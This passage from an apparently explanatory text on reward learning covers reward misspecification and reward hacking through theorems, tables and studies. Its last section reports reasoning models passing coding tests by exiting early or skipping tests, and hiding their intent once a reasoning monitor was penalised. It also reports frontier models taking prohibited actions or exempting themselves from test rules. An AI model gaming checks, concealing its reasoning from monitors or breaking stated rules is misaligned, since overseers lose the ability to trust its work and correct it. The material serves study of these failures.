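The aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state for every step in each of the other two, so it earns (20 − 1)/17 ≈ 1.12 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

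The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. If the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental state's value is 16.76 and the goal's is 18.88. Now suppose the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

| β | Proxy reward, instrumental state | Average proxy reward, moving on | Average proxy reward, staying | Agent's choice | True average reward |
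|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | −1 | Move on | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.78 | Move on | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | 2.55 | Stay | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | 16.76 | Stay | −1 |

The agent switches to the worst policy when β passes about 0.13. At β = 0.2, it can collect a proxy reward of 2.55 at every step by staying in the instrumental state. The goal's proxy reward is still far higher, at 19.78, but after going there the agent spends a long time in the common state.

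Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum β above 0, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For β = 0.1, this means M above 900 and ε below 1/30, although the table shows that less extreme values can be enough.

A second theorem shows how reward learning can produce the extreme case, β = 1. It assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the true value of the state where it ends, while the algorithm assumes they judge it by partial return, the sum of its rewards alone. It also assumes that people compare single steps from the same state, that these comparisons connect all the states, and that there is unlimited data. The learned reward of each state then equals its value plus a constant. With ε = 1/15, this reward leads to the worst policy when M is above about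 1.08. With longer clips, the algorithm learns some mixture of reward and value.

Learning values is much worse than learning advantages, even though in both cases people are thinking about what comes after the clip. An advantage compares the agent's position before and after a step. Staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of −2.12, because the agent loses 1 and gives up the average of 1.12 that it could have earned. A reward that depends only on the state, as a value does, is the same whether the agent has just arrived or has been waiting there for an hour.

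Both theorems apply only to this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in environments where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often and can spend a lot of time in states with high value but below-average reward.

They point to a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and co-authors, who used learned rewards to train agents on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward on the ladder indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. The learned reward probably wasn't an exact mixture of reward and value, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the failure looks much the same.

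### Separating goals from beliefs

An algorithm can avoid this confusion by learning reward and expected later value separately. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model choices with the bootstrapped return:

score = partial return + V(end)

Here V is the return the person expects after the clip, whether or not she is right. The algorithm fits the reward function and V together, then trains the agent on the reward function alone.

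The algorithm can separate the reward from V because the reward counts at every step and V counts only once, for the final state. In the three-state example, suppose the agent waits in the instrumental state for one step in one clip and two steps in another. Both clips end in the same state, so V is the same. If people prefer the shorter wait, the algorithm can infer that waiting is unwelcome in itself, however promising the state is.

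This model also allows for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. One clip shows it stepping to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. She chooses the first because she wrongly believes the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. An algorithm that assumes regret and knows the real map would infer that she wants the robot at the left edge. An algorithm that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute her choice to V and still learn that she wants the treasure.

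Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. First, some reward function must express the person's preferences between endless futures, including gambles over them. Second, she must judge each clip by the future she imagines after it, and in that imagined future the clip must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Then, if a reward function and V together match all her choices between clips, that reward function ranks the futures as she does.

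The model also works if people choose by partial return, since the algorithm can then learn that V is 0 everywhere. An algorithm that assumes partial return can't adapt in the same way to people who think ahead. The drawback of the more flexible model is that the algorithm has to learn two functions from the same choices.

### Comparing imagined trajectories

To collect clips, somebody has to run policies, including bad ones. This can be slow or dangerous, for instance if the agent controls a patient's insulin. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, introduced a method called EARS, which learns from comparisons of imagined trajectories instead:

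1. Two copies of a language model, one playing a person with a goal and the other an interviewer, agree on a few features that matter and write code to measure them.
2. A program invents pairs of trajectories, each of which is just a list of feature totals. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features.
3. The program selects a pair on which the reward functions that fit the earlier answers disagree strongly.
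4. A person or a language model chooses between the two, and the program updates the weight of each feature.

For example, the robot's owner could compare a trip of 6 moves and one dirty rug with a trip of 9 moves and a clean rug. Neither route exists in her house, but her choice still suggests whether d is above or below 3, if each move costs 1. Because the totals cover the whole trip, she doesn't have to guess what happens next, which largely avoids the choice between partial return and regret.

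EARS was tested on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and controlling autonomous vehicles on a highway. Each task had two true reward functions. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match, measured how well a learned reward function ranked 500 trajectories.

They compared EARS with simply asking a language model to write the reward function. In the following comparison, both methods used the same detailed description of the true reward, and a language model answered EARS's questions:

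| Task | What the true reward includes | Direct request | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Critical cases, strictness and changes of rules, tightening when infections are low | Near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic | The same, without the last item | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Health risk and insulin use | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Cost of treatment and of low blood sugar | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic | Speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
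| Traffic | Average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The direct request worked well for average speed, which is easy to write as a formula, but it often failed for rewards with several parts. The descriptions were very detailed because a language model had written them after reading the code of the true reward. The description for the first pandemic reward even included trade-offs between objectives, such as one more percentage point of the population in critical condition being as bad as going from no restrictions to the strictest ones. The resulting reward functions still scored near 0. For the first insulin reward, the detailed description raised the score only from 0.16, with no description of the objectives, to 0.21.

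EARS did poorly on the first traffic reward. It scored 0.20 with the detailed description and near 0 with a simpler one that a careful person might write. The direct request scored 0.27 with the simpler description. On the first insulin reward, however, EARS scored 0.85 with the simpler description, about the same as with the detailed one.

In another experiment, the researchers used the true reward instead of a language model to answer the comparisons. After 2,000 comparisons with some random errors, EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin rewards. These scores may be too high. The true reward couldn't score imagined trajectories directly, so the researchers used a substitute, which they fitted to the true reward's rankings of the test trajectories.

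Much of the success depended on choosing good features. When the program used the simulator's raw measurements instead, the score on the second pandemic reward fell from 0.94 to about 0.

The researchers didn't train policies on the learned rewards, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would behave well. They also didn't have people answer the comparisons. A person may find it hard to choose between two lists of totals, especially if the lists describe a pandemic or a patient that could never exist.

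## What agents do when the reward is misspecified

The reward function an agent trains on, whether a designer writes it or an algorithm learns it from comparisons, usually differs from one that captures exactly what the designer wants. Researchers call the first the proxy reward and the other the true reward. The proxy is misspecified if the two rank some behaviours differently. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that reduces true reward.

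Suppose the true cost to the robot's owner is 5 for a dirty rug and 1 for each move. The true returns are then 1 for the short route, 2 for the long route and 0 for stopping, so the robot should take the long route.

### Kinds of error

One kind of error is a missing term. If the designer leaves the rug out of the reward, the short route returns 6 and the long one 2. With a step cost of c, the short route returns 4c more than the long one, so the robot crosses the rug whenever c is above zero, however expensive the rug is.

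The missing term does so much damage here because crossing the rug saves moves, so the rest of the reward favors crossing it. When the rest of the reward doesn't favor the unwanted behavior, the agent may simply keep behaving as it did before. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from models that turn questions into database queries. A reward that checks only the result gives full marks to a query that searches an unnecessary extra table, as long as the answer is right. In simulated training, errors of this kind appeared in 20% of queries both at the start and after 2,000 steps, while errors that usually changed the answer fell from 30% to 0.4%.

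A second kind of misspecification is a wrong weight. If the rug penalty is 3 instead of 5, the short route returns 3 and the robot crosses the rug. If the penalty is 4.5, the short route returns 1.5 and the robot still correctly takes the long route. Most of the driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked have this fault, because they penalise crashes, but not enough.

The third kind is a wrong measurement, where the reward depends on something that usually, but not always, accompanies what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over. Another robot, trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera.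 A measurement can also cover too little. If a camera sees only half the rug, the robot can avoid the penalty by crossing the other half.

Krakovna and colleagues also count bugs in simulators as specification errors. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. This worked only because the designer had wrongly assumed that the simulated physics would rule it out.

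### A bad reward or a badly trained agent

An agent can also behave badly because it hasn't learned enough, and one can't always tell the difference by watching it. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows this in a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight moves from the start and gives a reward of 10. The nearest pit is four moves away, and falling into it ends the episode. Every other move costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to 5 and then to 20:

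| Pit reward | Return for the nearest pit | Return for the goal | Best policy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in all 10 runs |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in all 10 runs |

At 20, the agent does exactly what earns it the most reward. At 5, it earns less than it could, because the pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn that the goal is worth more. More exploration could fix the problem at 5, but at 20 it would only make the agent more confident in choosing the pit.

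The pit becomes the best choice when its reward R exceeds 7.774, since 0.857R − 0.285 is then greater than 6.38. This threshold depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the goal returns 9.3 and the pit returns R − 0.3, so the threshold would be 9.6.

Jueng first classified the case with a pit reward of 5 as reward hacking, but corrected this after computing the best policy. That reward is still a problem because falling into a pit scores higher than wandering around until time runs out, so an agent that hasn't found the goal will favor the pit. A definition of reward hacking therefore has to specify whether a proxy must rank every pair of policies correctly or only lead to a good policy in the end.

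### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, require every pair to be right. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. One of them may still treat two policies as equal when the other doesn't.

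In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The numbers are the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen:

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms reverses |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Two rooms are always truly better than one |
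| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

The designer can therefore leave out some details, but only if they matter less together than any detail she includes.

Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, while another always cleans the attic and never cleans the kitchen. The second policy has a higher proxy return than the first (1 compared with 0.9) but a lower true return (1 compared with 1.9).

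Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. Among all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (discounted number of times π takes a in s)

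For the robot with two routes, let p be the probability of the short route and q that of the long one. With a rug penalty of 4.5 instead of 5, the returns are

Proxy: 1.5p + 2q

True: p + 2q

If p rises by 0.1 and q falls by 0.06, the proxy return rises by 0.03 and the true return falls by 0.02. Because both formulas are linear, the returns change by these amounts whatever the starting values of p and q, as long as the new values are possible. Policies with the same proxy return lie on a line, and the lines for different proxy returns are parallel. The lines for the true return are also parallel to each other, but have a different slope. Wherever a proxy line crosses a true line, the robot can change its policy to raise one return while lowering the other. This is impossible only if both sets of lines have the same slope and both returns rise in the same direction, in which case the two rewards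 rank all policies alike.

This pair is hackable even though the proxy ranks the three trajectories correctly and its best policy is also best under the true reward. Restricting attention to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because such policies can still vary in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that any finite set with at least two different policies has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward and doesn't treat all the policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, as do those of the short route, the long route and a coin toss between them. A proxy that ranks one route above the other must rank the coin toss in between,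 so any proxy either matches the true ranking, reverses it or treats all three policies as equal. If the coin toss is replaced with stopping, a proxy that only gives a reward of 10 for arriving ranks the two routes equally and above stopping, which reverses none of the true rankings.

The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Even if the reward is correct, a model with wrong transition probabilities will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks them all correctly or treats them all as equal. The paper also bounds the size of these reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.001, then at γ = 0.9 one policy can't be better than another by more than 0.1 in the model and worse by more than 0.1 in reality. At γ = 0.99 this simple bound rises to 10, because small errors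 accumulate over a longer future.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal, even between two policies that no learning algorithm would ever come across. For example, they say a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank doing so too low.

### Falling below a base policy

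Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a proxy by what happens when an agent optimises it. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and set two conditions:

1. The proxy and true rewards must be positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
2. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

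The first condition excludes numbers that were never a sensible proxy. The second sets a threshold below which the designer would have done better not to train the agent. They call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal under it falls below this threshold.

For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive as usual. But self-driving cars that maximise it can block a motorway's on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway never has to slow down, which leaves the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under the base policy did not reveal the problem.

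This suggests penalising the agent for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. If r is the correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the rewards it receives, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy return by 0.5. If χ² is 0.25, the true return must have risen by at least 0.25. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true return may have fallen. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that ever goes where the base policy never does.

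They tested this on five tasks. Higher true returns are better:

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
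| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking on every task. In the last one, the robot could make all the tomatoes look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The penalty prevented hacking on all five tasks, but it produced little of the possible improvement on the pandemic task. The results also make the penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best of several penalty sizes, and a designer without the true reward couldn't tell which size was best.

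### Cases on which the definitions differ

The two definitions often disagree about whether a proxy is hackable:

| Case | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rug penalty of 4.5 instead of 5 | Hackable | Not hackable, as the best policy is right |
| Pit reward of 5 instead of −10, with a base policy that reaches the goal | Hackable | Not hackable, for the same reason |
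| True reward with its sign reversed | Hackable | Not a proxy at all |
| No rug penalty, with a base policy that always takes the long route | Hackable | Hackable |
| No rug penalty, with a base policy that takes the short route half the time and otherwise stops | Hackable | Not hackable |
| Reward only for arriving, with three possible choices and a base policy that takes the long route | Unhackable | Hackable |

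In the fourth and fifth cases, the robot learns the same behaviour from the same proxy. Always taking the short route has a true return of 1, which is worse than the long route's 2 but better than the other base policy's 0.5. So under the second definition, an agent that dirties an expensive rug on every trip isn't hacking its reward if the base policy had a lower true return.

In the last case, the robot can choose only the short route, the long route or stopping. The proxy doesn't reverse any of the true rankings, but it ranks the two routes equally, so training may replace the long route with the short one.

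The first definition is useful for guarantees because it requires no assumptions about how training proceeds. But almost every proxy fails it, so it can't help a designer choose between two imperfect ones. The second is useful for a particular project if the designer has a base policy she would be content to use.

### More capable agents

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that small errors in a reward matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a worse one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine proxies in four simulated environments. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured the true reward:

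| Environment | Error in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for illness | No | No |
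| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid, an Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting instead of game score | No | No |
| Insulin | Patient's health instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward. On five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward, and on four of these the drop came suddenly at a certain size. When the proxy was average speed, for example, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the others, but larger networks stopped it on the ramp. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had no reason to expect this behaviour.

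One of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five other errors. These results don't show that wrong weights are generally safer, because there were only nine cases and Pan and colleagues chose both the errors and their sizes.

In the insulin task, the "true reward" also depends on whose aims count. Pan and colleagues defined it from the point of view of a patient with little money. Larger networks kept the patient healthier but used more insulin, so treatment cost more overall, even after savings on hospital visits. Laidlaw and colleagues later used health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

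In most of the environments, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report did little better than guessing on at least one of five tasks, and one did slightly worse.

These networks were small by later standards, and size is only one of the things that make an agent more capable. More training had a similar effect in River Raid, where the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent optimised a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. Newer evidence from language models suggests the same effect of training but is less clear about capability in general. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. But the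 later versions had also had more reinforcement learning, so the experiments can't separate the effect of greater ability from that of a stronger habit of pleasing graders.

### Errors that do no harm, or help

An error in a reward can also be harmless, and occasionally it can speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a language model that learns by policy gradient to answer a single prompt. The model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, an answer's score changes at a rate of

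probability of the answer × its advantage

An answer that is already likely can therefore gain ground faster than a better one that is rare. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62:

| | Advantage | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 1.62 | 0.016 |
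| Mediocre answer | 1.42 | 0.284 |

The mediocre answer's score rises about 17 times as fast, and soon the model gives that answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best answer has an advantage of only about 0.2. Because the model also rarely gives the best answer by then, it takes a very long time to learn it.

If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and the model moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

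They also identify two kinds of harmless error. If an answer's proxy reward is wrong but below the starting average, the model will generally avoid it, which does no harm unless it was the best answer. An error also has little effect if the answer is very unlikely at the start, because the model hardly learns from it.

The second result holds only for a limited amount of training, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the traffic experiments, in which the cars learned something that human drivers almost never do. The probability that counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may become harmful in a longer one.

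The proofs also assume that training uses the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates it from samples. The result about mediocre answers assumes that learning about one answer doesn't affect the scores of others. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the first may help the model learn the second, and the reward error would then be less useful.

An experiment by Shang and colleagues supports the general idea with a real model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while with the stricter reward it learned both. When the two were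 about equally hard, both rewards usually worked. There were also exceptions in which partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

Knowing which errors are harmful helps only modestly in choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the language models improved. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when they ignored errors that were probably harmless, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

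### Repairing a reward from feedback

Since a proxy is often wrong about only a few kinds of step, it may be easier to correct it than to learn a new reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction g to the designer's proxy:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

Their method, PBRR, repeats four steps:

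1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, which needn't be very good.
3. Ask a person which trajectory she prefers in each pair.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

Suppose the designer left the rug out of the proxy reward. The robot learns the short route, with a proxy return of 6, while the reference policy takes the long route, with a return of 2. The owner prefers the long route, so the correction has to close a gap of 4, either by raising the long route's return or by lowering the short route's. PBRR favours lowering the short route's return, because reward hacking usually involves behaviour that the proxy scores too highly. It also discourages corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both biases weaken over time, in case the proxy has other faults.

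A single comparison doesn't show which of the four moves on the short route was the problem. The correction might penalise the first move instead of the rug, which would work in this house but could mislead the robot in another.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on traffic, pandemic rules, insulin doses and the tomato task. It matched or beat every other method they tried, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising departures from the reference policy. After two rounds of corrections, it clearly outperformed the other methods on every task except traffic, where one of them did equally well. It still worked when the reference policy acted at random.

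The researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some simulated mistakes, instead of collecting them from people. They ran each method only three times. When they trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer, performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task. A repaired reward can therefore work for the amount of training the designer tried but fail with more.

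They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, with the reference policy as the base. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, it rules out hacking only between those two policies. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and judge trajectories by regret, and that the correction fits every answer.

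### Exploited rewards in language models

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in training a language model. An OpenAI reasoning model was rewarded for passing tests on coding tasks, and it learned to end the program before all the tests had run or to raise an error that caused the tests to be skipped. Code that didn't work could still earn the reward, because the reward measured only whether the tests reported a failure.

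The researchers could often spot such plans by having another language model read the reasoning. But when they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. The penalty was also a proxy, since it measured what the model wrote instead of what it did.

Finished models also cheat. Every frontier model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put through a set of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a test or took an action the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI used a language model to check the full record of each attempt for violations, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the checker may have missed some. The Decoder reports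 that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI also warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat at the same rate, because they may find methods that are harder to detect.

Such results don't by themselves show that the reward in training was wrong. The model may never have faced a similar rule in training, so it had no chance to learn from the reward to obey one. An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward, as when the goal in every training maze is the only red object and the agent learns to look for red objects. Or the model may not have trained for long enough, like the agent in the grid that fell into the pit although its reward favoured the goal.

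Sometimes the test is at fault. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solve a task with information they weren't supposed to have, for example because the test environment exposes it. If nobody told the agent not to use this information, using it may be a reasonable way to do the task.

In the grid, Jueng could compute the best policy under the written reward and compare it with what the agent did. Nobody can do this for a large language model, but a developer can look at the training records. If attempts that cheated scored higher than honest attempts at the same task, the reward was wrong, as it was in OpenAI's coding tasks. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't compare those scores.
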